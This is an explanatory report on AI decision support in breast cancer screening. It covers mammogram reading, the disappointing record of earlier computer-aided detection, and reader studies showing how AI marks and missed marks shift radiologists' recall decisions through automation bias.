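# AI decision support in breast cancer screening: how readers respond to it and how its place in the workflow changes outcomes

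## How does breast screening work, and what does an AI tool add?

In breast cancer screening, women without symptoms have regular X-rays to find cancers early, when treatment works better. The images are called mammograms, and the person who interprets them is called a reader. Readers are radiologists or, in Britain, often specially trained radiographers. Few of the women who attend have cancer. In England, 2.15 million women attended in 2024/25 and screening found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000 women, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026). The NHS Breast Screening Programme expects each reader to report at least 4,000 screening cases a year. At the national rate, a reader who reports 4,000 cases a year would see about 36 cancers found by screening.

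Developers train artificial intelligence (AI) software on large collections of past mammograms with known outcomes until it can estimate how suspicious a new examination looks. A screening service can now use that estimate to direct a reader to a suspicious area, decide who reads which examinations, or replace one of its readers. The effect on patients depends on how the service uses the software and how readers respond to it.

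### From the X-ray to the decision

In a standard examination, a radiographer takes four images, X-raying each breast once from above (the craniocaudal view) and once at an angle from the side (the mediolateral oblique view). Most American facilities can also perform digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of thin slices. In March 2025, 8,266 of the 8,963 certified mammography facilities in the United States had the equipment, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *MQSA National Statistics*.

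The reader compares the two breasts, looks at any mammograms from earlier rounds, and then either returns the woman to routine screening or recalls her, which means calling her back for the further tests needed before cancer can be diagnosed. Clinic staff take more images, often add an ultrasound scan, and remove a small tissue sample (a biopsy) if they still suspect cancer. English services referred 68,664 women for further checks in 2023/24 and found cancer in 16,677 of them, about one in four, according to NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025).

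American readers record their conclusions in the categories of BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System of the American College of Radiology (ACR). Each category ties a level of suspicion to an action. The ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) sets out the current version:

| Category | Meaning | What follows | Likelihood of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | More imaging, or comparison with earlier mammograms | Not given |
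| 1 | Negative | Routine screening | Essentially 0% |
| 2 | Benign | Routine screening | Essentially 0% |
| 3 | Probably benign | Six-month follow-up or continued surveillance | Above 0%, up to 2% |
| 4 | Suspicious | Biopsy | Above 2%, below 95% |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | Biopsy | 95% or more |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | Treatment | Not given |

Category 4 is so wide that the ACR divides it into 4A, 4B and 4C, at 10% and 50% likelihood of cancer. Readers usually assign category 0 when they recall someone from screening. But *BI-RADS v2025* (Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reader who already considers a finding suspicious should assign category 4 or 5 directly. British readers use a shorter scale, M1 to M5, and recall anyone scored M3 or above.

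Some of the women whom the reader clears will develop a lump or another symptom before their next invitation and be diagnosed with an interval cancer, meaning a cancer found after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one. The tumour may have been visible on the mammogram, too faint to see, or not yet there. England invites women every three years, so a service there has to wait about that long to learn how many interval cancers followed a given round of screening.

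### One reader or two

Most mammograms in the United States have a single reader. Most European programmes use double reading, in which two readers assess each mammogram, and England requires it. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports a Dutch series of 99,013 examinations in which the first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women and found another 82 cancers. This raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women and recall from 3.0% to 3.6%. Of the additional recalls, 13% found cancer, compared with 21% of the first readers' recalls.

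When two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, a further human review that decides whether to recall the patient. Either a third reader or a small panel does this review. Some English services arbitrate only disagreements, while others also review cases that both readers want to recall. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined five English services and found that the share of mammograms going to arbitration ranged from 2.7% to 12.1%.

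Arbitrators never see mammograms that both readers passed, so they can remove recalls but cannot find cancers that both readers missed. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of arbitration by asking 22 readers to arbitrate again the flagged cases among 45,602 women from two London centres. When both initial readers were human, arbitration raised the share of women without cancer who were cleared from 91.3% to 96.5%, but it also dismissed about 7% of the cancers that the original screening had caught.

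Programmes also differ on whether the second reader is blinded, meaning unable to see the first reader's decision. In England, the reading software lets readers choose blinding, in which case the screen shows only that a colleague has entered an opinion. In Scotland, the second reader starts out blinded but can choose to see the first reader's decision, as *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes.

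Seeing the first reader's decision appears to affect the second reader's judgement. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed 1.1 million English screens, about a third of them with a blinded second reader. Among women attending for the first time whom the first reader wanted to recall, the second reader agreed in 69.8% of cases when blinded and in 74.7% when not. When the first reader gave the all-clear, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of women either way. Where a service arbitrates only disagreements, each extra agreement to recall sends a woman to the clinic without a review that might have spared her the visit. The centres chose whether to blind their second readers, so some of the difference may come from other differences between centres. First readers at blinded centres also recalled slightly fewer women, which blinding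 the second reader is unlikely to have caused.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have cancer. The readers recall 400 women, 45 of whom have cancer.

| | Recalled | Not recalled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| No cancer | 355 | 9,585 | 9,940 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the screen flags, here 45 out of 60, or 75%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the screen clears, here 9,585 out of 9,940, or 96.4%. The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened, here 4.5. The positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who have cancer, here 45 out of 400, or 11%.

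Specificity is the easiest of these measures to misread. Because nearly everyone who attends does not have breast cancer, a fall of one percentage point would send about 99 more women without cancer to the clinic, increasing recalls by a quarter.

Screening programmes differ on these measures. Lee, Abraham and colleagues (2023), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, found that American readers using tomosynthesis recalled 8.3% of women and detected 5.8 cancers per 1,000, with a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 92.2%. That is roughly seven cancers for every 100 recalls, far fewer than in England. The women screened in the two countries differ in age and in how often they attend, so the gap does not measure the readers' skill.

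Sensitivity also depends on how long investigators wait before they count the cancers. Lee and colleagues counted those diagnosed within 12 months. Kelly and colleagues followed British women for 39 months, long enough to include interval cancers and most of those found at the next screening round, and the AI system they tested had a sensitivity of 54.1%. When they counted only the cancers found by the original screening, the same system's sensitivity on the same mammograms was 91.3%. The second figure is higher because it leaves out every cancer that the original readers missed. Published sensitivities are comparable only if the follow-up is the same.

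### What the software produces

Google developed the system used in both British studies, which is fairly typical of current tools. It takes the four standard images and draws boxes around areas that may be cancer. It scores each box using features of both the boxed area and the whole examination, and the highest box score becomes the score for the examination. It cannot process examinations of women with breast implants or examinations without exactly four images. In the London study, these exclusions removed 8.7% of women, who would still need two human readers.

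The software classes a mammogram as suspicious if its score is above a chosen threshold, called the operating point, and as normal if it is below. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women. Kelly and colleagues chose a threshold that favoured sensitivity. The software then flagged 6.5% of women, while the first human reader had recalled 5.5%. The flagged group contained 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 7.5 in the group the reader recalled.

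Researchers often summarise performance across all possible thresholds as the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. Google's system reached 0.978 on cancers that the original screening had found. The AUC measures how well the software ranks mammograms, but not how many women a service would recall.

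The score also differs from a BI-RADS category such as 4B, which carries a stated 10% to 50% chance of cancer. An AI score of 60 out of 100 does not necessarily mean a 60% chance of cancer, and Kelly and colleagues noted that their model's scores were not calibrated well enough to serve as probabilities. Some systems print a score beside each marked area, while Google's shows the boxes whose scores exceed the operating point but hides the numbers.

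A service can give this output one of several jobs, or combine them:

- Decision support: a reader sees the marks or scores and makes the decision.
- Triage: the score settles how many people, if any, read the mammogram.
- Second reader: the software replaces one of the two human readers.
- Extra check: the software examines mammograms after the human reading and sends suspicious ones back for another look.
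- Autonomous clearance: the software clears low-risk mammograms and nobody reads them.

### How a suggestion can mislead

Except in autonomous clearance, a person still reads the mammogram or reviews the flag, and the software can lead that person into new kinds of error. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion when it is wrong. A reader may recall a healthy woman because the software marked her mammogram, or clear a woman with cancer because it did not. Under-reliance means dismissing a correct suggestion. Anchoring means letting one piece of information pull a judgement towards it, as when a reader correctly decides to clear a mammogram but reverses the decision after seeing a high score.

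Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, reproduce two cases from an earlier experiment that illustrate how much AI support can change readers' decisions. Fourteen radiologists read the mammograms of a 71-year-old woman with invasive cancer. Four recalled her when reading unaided and 11 did so with AI support; the other three saw a correct mark and did not act on it. For a 62-year-old woman without cancer, recalls fell from 12 of the 14 to seven with AI support. The software helped in both cases, but they are illustrations and not a representative sample. Readers who are influenced this much by good advice may well be swayed by bad advice too.

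### Why the software's own accuracy is not enough

In the example of 10,000 women, the readers found 45 of the 60 cancers and missed 15. Suppose they now use software with a sensitivity of 80%, which flags 48 of the 60 cancers, including 38 that the readers would have found anyway and ten that they would have missed. If the readers accept all ten new flags, the total rises to 55. If they accept only three, it rises to 48. If they accept three but also dismiss four cancers that they had noticed and the software had not flagged, the total falls to 44, one fewer than they found without the software. The software's sensitivity is 80% in all three cases, but the result depends on how far its misses overlap with the readers' misses and on what the readers do with each flag. A test of the software alone can measure neither.

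Simulations on past mammograms cannot show how readers would respond to AI. Danish researchers used more than 249,000 past mammograms to calculate what would have happened if AI had replaced one of the readers or sorted the examinations by risk. They could calculate the overlap between AI and human readings, but the readers had made their decisions without AI. The researchers warned that automation bias might appear in real use, according to *AI as a second reader in mammography*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America.

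When Warren and colleagues included human arbitration, much of the software's apparent advantage disappeared. With AI as the second reader, it and the first human reader together flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later surfaced as interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures fell to 8.8% and 5.9%. The arbitrators had some reason to be sceptical, since they correctly overruled about three-quarters of the AI's flags on women without cancer. Some of the AI's correct flags were also less useful than they looked. On its own, the software flagged the examinations for 27% of the interval cancers, but it placed its box on the tumour for only 16%. In the rest of the flagged cases, the box directed the arbitrators to the wrong part of the breast.

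## Did earlier computer-aided detection improve screening?

American radiologists began using computer-aided detection (CAD) in the late 1990s. The software marked suspicious areas on each mammogram for the radiologist to check. It predated the deep learning behind current tools and was much less accurate. Most American screening clinics adopted it, but large studies of routine practice found little or no benefit.

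### Approval and spread

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a CAD system, the ImageChecker M1000, on 26 June 1998. Under the approval order in the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998), the radiologist completes a first reading and only then looks at the system's marks, which point to areas that may deserve a second look. CAD was therefore meant to catch oversights. If readers kept to this sequence and never withdrew a recall because a mark was absent, CAD could lead them to find more cancers and raise more false alarms, but it could not cause them to miss a cancer.

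The early evidence was promising. Oncology News International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* cited studies in which radiologists' detection rose from about 80 to almost 88 of every 100 cancers. The FDA (2002) approved a labelling change that let the manufacturer state that the system could lead to earlier detection of up to 23.4% of the cancers found in women who had a screening mammogram 9 to 24 months earlier. However, much of the early research tested whether the software could mark cancers on selected mammograms, rather than what readers did with the marks.

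Clinics were slow to adopt CAD until insurers paid for it. In 2000, Congress required Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, to cover CAD, according to Health Imaging's *AIM*. Nafziger (2010) reported in *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision* that CAD use then rose from around 5% of Medicare's screening mammograms in 2001 to about 27% in 2003. By 2008 the figure was 74% (81% in private offices and 70% in hospitals), according to *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010).

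### What happened in American clinics

The dispute over whether CAD worked grew in April 2007, when a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published an analysis of 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states (Imaging Technology News, 2007). Seven of the facilities had started using CAD between 1998 and 2002, so the researchers could compare their results before and after they adopted it.

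Specificity at those seven facilities fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so about 30 more women in every 1,000 without cancer had a positive screen. Biopsies rose by about 20%. The cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women with cancer had mammograms read with CAD, so the increase could easily be due to chance. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, rose from 28% to 37% of the cancers found. CAD tended to mark calcifications, and DCIS often appears on a mammogram as these specks of calcium. Since DCIS tends to progress more slowly than invasive cancer, finding more of it may save fewer lives than finding the same number of invasive cancers.

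One objection was that the radiologists were still learning to use CAD. Fenton's team left out the first three months at each facility and got similar results, but three months may be too short. In a later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 1998 to 2006, the loss at facilities that adopted CAD was much smaller, according to NEJM Clinician. Specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, recall rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, and sensitivity did not change. By contrast, a study led by Gromet found that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity but also slightly increased recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*.

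*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) answered several of the objections to the early work. It used digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, when CAD was more familiar, and compared 495,818 examinations read with CAD against 129,807 read without it. The 271 radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations with or without CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Neither difference was statistically significant. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the findings.

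Radiologists who used CAD might have differed in skill from those who did not, so Lehman and colleagues also looked at the 107 who had read mammograms both with and without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. This difference is the study's most worrying result, but the researchers urged caution because it comes from a subgroup and radiologists may have used CAD for the harder mammograms. The case against paying extra for CAD is firmer. Medicare paid roughly $7 an examination and many private insurers paid more than $20, so CAD was costing the United States over $400 million a year. Fenton called on Congress to stop the payments in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*.

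### Why a British trial gave a better result

CADET II, a randomised trial at three English centres, tested whether one reader with CAD could replace two readers. Gilbert and colleagues assigned 31,057 women to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in a 1:1:28 ratio (*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, 2008). For 28 of every 30 women, the same mammogram was therefore read by both methods.

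Screening found 227 cancers among the women whose mammograms went through both methods. Double reading found 199 of them and single reading with CAD found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% for double reading and 3.9% for single reading with CAD, or about five more recalls per 1,000 women. Each method found cancers that the other missed, 29 for double reading and 28 for single reading with CAD. In a follow-up analysis, two readers did better on distortions in the breast tissue, while one reader with CAD did better on asymmetric densities (Yee, *Double readers top CAD in finding breast tissue deformities*).

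Much of the apparent conflict between CADET II and the American studies comes from their different comparisons. Fenton's and Lehman's teams compared readers who had CAD with readers who did not, most of them working alone. CADET II compared one reader using CAD with two readers, and had no group with a single unaided reader, so it did not measure how much the CAD marks added. Still, if a second reader normally finds extra cancers, as in the Dutch series, then a single reader with CAD who finds about as many as two readers has probably had some help from it.

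Several differences could explain why that help did not appear in the United States. CADET II compared two readings of the same woman's mammogram, while the American researchers compared different women and had to adjust statistically for the differences between them. English readers also see far more mammograms. At the American facilities using CAD in Fenton's study, about half of the mammograms were interpreted by radiologists who reported reading 2,000 or fewer a year. England now expects at least twice that number. A practised reader may find it easier to dismiss a false mark. Readers in a trial may also follow instructions more closely than readers in routine practice.

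The sensitivities in CADET II and the American studies are not comparable either, because CADET II counted only cancers that at least one of the two methods found, while the American studies also counted cancers diagnosed in the year after a negative screen.

### What readers did when CAD missed a cancer

Averages over thousands of mammograms show little about what happens when the software is wrong. In a British study, 50 readers interpreted the same 180 mammograms with and without CAD and did about equally well both times. CAD missed only about 16 of the cancers in that set, too few to show how readers responded to its failures. A group at City University London later studied that question.

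For *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled 60 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. CAD had marked the tumour in 10 of the cancers, marked only the wrong places in 11, and marked nothing in 9. Twenty readers saw the set with CAD's output, and 19 others later saw it without. The table gives the share of correct decisions, meaning recall for a cancer and no recall otherwise.

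| Mammogram | Readers with CAD | Readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, tumour marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Readers with and without CAD differed most on cancers that CAD had not marked. Even after the researchers excluded the six of the 30 cancers that were probably invisible on the mammogram, readers with CAD recalled only 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

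The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results. The readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including women whose tumours CAD had marked correctly, so they may have been more reluctant to recall in general. That could explain some of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers, but probably not all of it, because the gap on correctly marked cancers was only nine points and could have been chance. The set was also heavily enriched, with a far higher share of cancers than real screening, and CAD had failed on two-thirds of them, so the size of the effect in a clinic could be quite different.

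Many readers did not notice how badly the software performed. Only ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire afterwards. Of those ten, four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier study, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

Alberdi and colleagues suggested two ways a missing CAD mark could lead a reader to miss a cancer. The reader might search an unmarked mammogram less carefully, or might notice something ambiguous and decide it was harmless because CAD had not marked it. In the second case, the reader is using CAD to judge whether a finding is cancer, which it was not designed to do.

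A rough calculation shows why it was reasonable for readers to rely on a missing mark. In an earlier evaluation, CAD's sensitivity was around 90%, and in the 60-mammogram set it left 27% of the mammograms without cancer unmarked. If those figures applied to 10,000 women, 60 of whom had cancer, CAD would mark 7,310 mammograms, 54 of them with cancer, or 7.4 per 1,000. It would leave 2,690 unmarked, six of them with cancer, or 2.2 per 1,000. Compared with the starting rate of 6 per 1,000, a mark would raise the chance of cancer only slightly, while a missing mark would cut it by almost two-thirds. Readers who learned from experience to rely on a missing mark would usually be right, but they would be wrong about the six women whose cancers CAD had missed.

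### Which readers CAD helped and which it hurt

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the British study's data on 50 readers and 180 mammograms to see whether CAD had produced gains and losses that cancelled out in the average. They scored each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD, and each reader's skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, also without CAD. A reader with 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity scores 0.65, and a reader who recalls women at random scores 0.

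With CAD, the 44 readers who scored below 0.65 improved their sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, while the six best readers lost 14.5 points on the 15 difficult cancers. CAD had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the difficult ones, so it was least reliable where readers most needed help. On the other 11 difficult cancers, readers saw either no mark or a mark in the wrong place.

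The loss among the best readers is based on about 90 decisions, and Povyakalo and colleagues drew the boundaries between the groups after looking at the data. People selected for a high score also tend to score lower the next time, with or without a computer. The researchers considered that explanation and thought it unlikely, but a result based on so few decisions needs repeating before anyone relies on it. It does show how CAD could change many individual decisions in a trial that found no average effect.

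### Why CAD disappointed

False marks are the most obvious explanation. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a study of 120 mammograms, the software placed an average of 2.8 marks on each mammogram and at least one mark on 82% of those without cancer. All 19 radiologists recalled more women with CAD than without it, although 17 also caught more cancers. Lehman and colleagues estimated that in routine screening, even on the most optimistic view of CAD, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each additional cancer found.

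This explains the extra recalls and biopsies in Fenton's study well, but not Lehman's results, in which recall was no higher with CAD (8.7%) than without it (9.1%). By then radiologists had perhaps learned to dismiss most marks, possibly including useful ones. A mark also does little to help a reader who has already seen the abnormality and misjudged it. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* cites reviews of interval cancers in which readers had wrongly dismissed at least 40% of the abnormalities visible on earlier films.

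Another possibility is that radiologists did not read the films before looking at CAD's marks. The evidence for this is thin, because the large American studies did not record the reading order. Even the right order might not have been enough, since a reader can examine the films first and then dismiss a suspicious area because the software did not mark it. Alberdi's readers had instructions to examine the films before looking at CAD's output, and they still did badly on unmarked cancers.

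False reassurance fits the lack of gain in cancer detection better than false marks do, because cancers missed on unmarked mammograms would offset those found through correct marks. Lehman and colleagues suggested it as a possible reason for the lower sensitivity with CAD among radiologists who read both with and without it. They cited an earlier reader study in which radiologists were less likely to act on visible, non-calcified abnormalities when CAD had not marked them. The direct evidence comes from test sets, so it is unknown how many cancers clinics missed this way.

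Modern AI has removed much of the false-mark problem. In the British study by Kelly and colleagues, Google's system flagged 6.5% of women, a small fraction of what CAD used to mark. The scores that many current systems display could also help a reader who is unsure about an abnormality they have seen. However, better accuracy does not ensure that readers examine the mammogram before looking at the AI's output, and it may make false reassurance worse. Readers have even more reason to trust a clean result when the software leaves more than nine in ten mammograms unmarked and is nearly always right to do so. In an eye-tracking experiment described by Pesapane in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, readers using modern AI still looked less carefully at cancers it had missed.

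## How does an AI suggestion change what a reader sees and decides?

Current AI tools are right far more often than CAD was, so readers are usually right to take their output seriously. Researchers study what happens when the output is wrong by assembling sets of mammograms that include many AI mistakes and comparing how readers handle them. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* distinguishes two ways these mistakes can mislead a reader in mammography. The reader may recall a healthy woman because of a false alarm (an error of commission) or clear a woman with cancer because the AI did not flag it (an error of omission).

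Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, describes two cases from an experiment with 12 Dutch radiologists in which more radiologists made the wrong decision with AI than without it. A 59-year-old woman did not have cancer, but the AI rated her mammogram medium-high risk. Six radiologists recalled her when reading alone and ten when reading with AI. A 50-year-old woman had an invasive cancer that the AI rated only intermediate risk. Eight radiologists recalled her when reading alone and four when reading with AI. In a clinic, recalling the first woman would have led to needless tests, and not recalling the second might have delayed her diagnosis until she had a symptom or attended the next screening round.

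### Following a wrong category

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign a BI-RADS category to each of 50 mammograms. Beside each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product, with a realistic interface that included a heatmap colouring suspicious areas. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

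| Radiologists | Correct category when the AI was right | Correct category when the AI was wrong | Bias score when the AI's category was too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 2.4 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.2 |

When the AI gave wrong suggestions on 12 mammograms, inexperienced radiologists typically read two or three of them correctly, and very experienced radiologists five or six. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in practice, and that Dratsch was surprised wrong advice affected them too. When the AI was right, all three experience groups performed almost equally well. A department whose AI rarely errs could therefore have trouble telling which of its readers would notice a mistake.

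These percentages are based on whether the radiologist chose the correct category, so they are not rates of missed cancer or false recall. Choosing category 2 when category 1 was correct counts as a mistake, but the woman would return to routine screening either way, whereas choosing category 4 instead of category 2 would send her for a biopsy. The figures also compare mammograms that had correct suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done without AI.

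Experience seems to help readers most when the AI raises a false alarm. The last column of the table shows how far radiologists leaned towards too high a category, and the inexperienced group leaned more than three times as far as the very experienced one. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern in brain scans. When the AI marked harmless features as aneurysms, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI. That study had only nine readers and 20 scans, and its task was different from reading mammograms.

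Part of the effect may come from seeing any earlier opinion, whether from AI or a person. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. Cooper and colleagues found that second readers in England agreed with a recall more often when they could see the first reader's decision. But readers can be warier of software than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision after a wrong first reading by AI as after one by a person.

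### When the AI leaves a cancer unmarked

The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw an explicit category for every mammogram. Most commercial tools instead mark suspicious areas, so when they miss a tumour, no mark appears on it. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automation bias in action*, using real errors by a commercial tool from Lunit. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with AI, which marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100. An eye tracker followed their gaze.

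The researchers chose a set in which the AI was wrong almost half the time. It had missed 14 cancers and flagged 14 women without cancer. It was right about the other 32 women, 26 with cancer and six without.

For the 14 cancers the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) unaided to 39% (between five and six) with AI. For the 14 healthy women it wrongly flagged, readers' median specificity rose from 21% (three women cleared) unaided to 39% (between five and six) with AI. When the AI was wrong, readers using it therefore made more errors of omission (missed cancers), as expected, but fewer errors of commission (false alarms).

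One likely reason is that a mark is much easier to check than the absence of one. An experienced reader can look at the marked spot in both views and decide that it is harmless. If the AI fails to mark a cancer, the reader can find it only by searching the whole mammogram as thoroughly as they would without AI. Unmarked mammograms are also usually normal, so the absence of a mark reassures the reader, as it did with CAD.

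The low threshold for marks is another possible explanation. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, two with scores of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall when reading alone, but only two did so with AI. In the study, this mammogram counts as a false alarm by the AI. But a reader may take a score of 35% on a suspicious area as a reason not to recall, in which case the advice was helpful.

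The readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as Taib and colleagues found. Alberdi's readers with CAD also recalled fewer women than the comparison group, whether the software was right or wrong. Specificity in Taib's study also had far more room to rise than to fall, because unaided readers had wrongly recalled 11 of the 14 healthy women.

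A second experiment in the thesis by Gommers gives further reason to doubt that false marks are harmless. Nine Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, both with and without AI, in sessions whose order was randomized. The AI's output was misleading for 48 of the mammograms, because it either scored a cancer below 43 out of 100 and left it unmarked, or scored a healthy woman's mammogram at 43 or above. The published averages imply that nine of the 48 were cancers and 39 were false alarms.

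In 81 readings of the missed cancers, the nine radiologists recalled the woman 22 times when unaided, 16 times when they could click to see the AI's marks, and 10 times when the marks appeared at once. On the false alarms, specificity fell from 60% to about 57% with AI. None of these changes was statistically significant on its own. The AUC for the 48 mammograms, which uses the radiologists' finer suspicion ratings, did fall significantly, from 0.383 unaided to 0.230 with marks on request and 0.213 with immediate marks. Errors of omission therefore appeared in both experiments, but the improvement on false alarms appeared only in Taib's.

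An AUC of 0.383 is worse than chance, meaning that even without AI, the radiologists tended to rate the healthy women in this group as more suspicious than the women with cancer. The AI had made its errors on mammograms that also mislead people, so the radiologists were least able to correct it on the cases it got wrong. On the 102 mammograms that the AI had scored accurately, its support raised the radiologists' AUC from 0.899 to about 0.97.

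The changes in gaze were much smaller than the changes in decisions. When Taib's readers viewed cancers the AI had missed, their rate of fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. On the AI's false alarms, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that correct suggestions did not change the readers' fixations, and quotes the researchers' view that readers searched the missed cancers with less effort and reviewed the false marks more superficially. Both are plausible, but a 6% drop in the rate of fixations can hardly explain by itself why readers missed almost half of the cancers they had found alone. Readers probably looked at many of these cancers and judged them harmless.

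### Where attention goes when the AI is usually right

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms, 75 with cancer and 75 without, using Transpara, a commercial AI tool from ScreenPoint Medical. The radiologists had read the same mammograms unaided in an earlier study, at least 52 days before. Transpara showed an overall risk category when each mammogram opened, and the radiologists could click to see marks and scores for the suspicious areas.

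On this set the AI alone had an AUC of 0.99. With its support, the radiologists' average AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Their sensitivity went from 81.7% to 87.2% and their specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, though chance could account for either change. The breakdown in Gommers shows where decisions moved:

| AI risk category | Mammograms with cancer | Sensitivity, unaided | Sensitivity, with AI | Mammograms without cancer | Specificity, unaided | Specificity, with AI |
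|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | – | – | 47 | 93.8% | 98.2% |
| Intermediate | 4 | 46% | 40% | 24 | 86.8% | 85.8% |
| Medium-high | 12 | 54.9% | 61.8% | 4 | 46% | 40% |
| Very high | 59 | 89.5% | 95.6% | 0 | – | – |

Radiologists improved most at the two ends of the scale, where the AI was confident and correct. They did slightly worse on the four cancers the AI rated intermediate and the four healthy women it rated medium-high. Each of those losses was only three readings out of 48, which is weak evidence, but they are consistent with the results of experiments in which the AI made more errors.

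Eye tracking showed that the radiologists searched less of the breast when they had AI support. The researchers drew a circle around each fixation to represent the area a reader can take in at a glance, then measured how much of the breast the circles covered. Coverage fell from 11.1% without AI to 9.5% with it. Within the AI-assisted readings, it was 7.5% before the radiologists switched on the marks and 4.7% afterwards. With AI, they also looked at the tumours for longer, 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. They did not reach them any sooner, perhaps because they began with their usual search before asking for the marks.

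Gommers and colleagues interpret this narrower search as more efficient, and on their mammograms it was. Experienced radiologists also tend to look at less of an image than novices and still perform better. But the AI had put none of the cancers in its low-risk category, so the radiologists risked little by paying less attention to the areas it had not marked. The same habit could make them miss a cancer outside those areas, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

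The researchers also used gaze data to classify the missed cancers. A miss was a search error if the radiologist never looked at the tumour, a recognition error if they looked for a second or less, and a decision error if they looked for longer but did not recall the patient. Radiologists missed cancers in 165 readings when unaided and 115 with AI. The published percentages imply that search and recognition errors together fell from about 71 to 34, while decision errors fell from about 94 to 81. AI seems to have helped more with noticing tumours than with judging them, although the shift in the mix of errors was not statistically significant.

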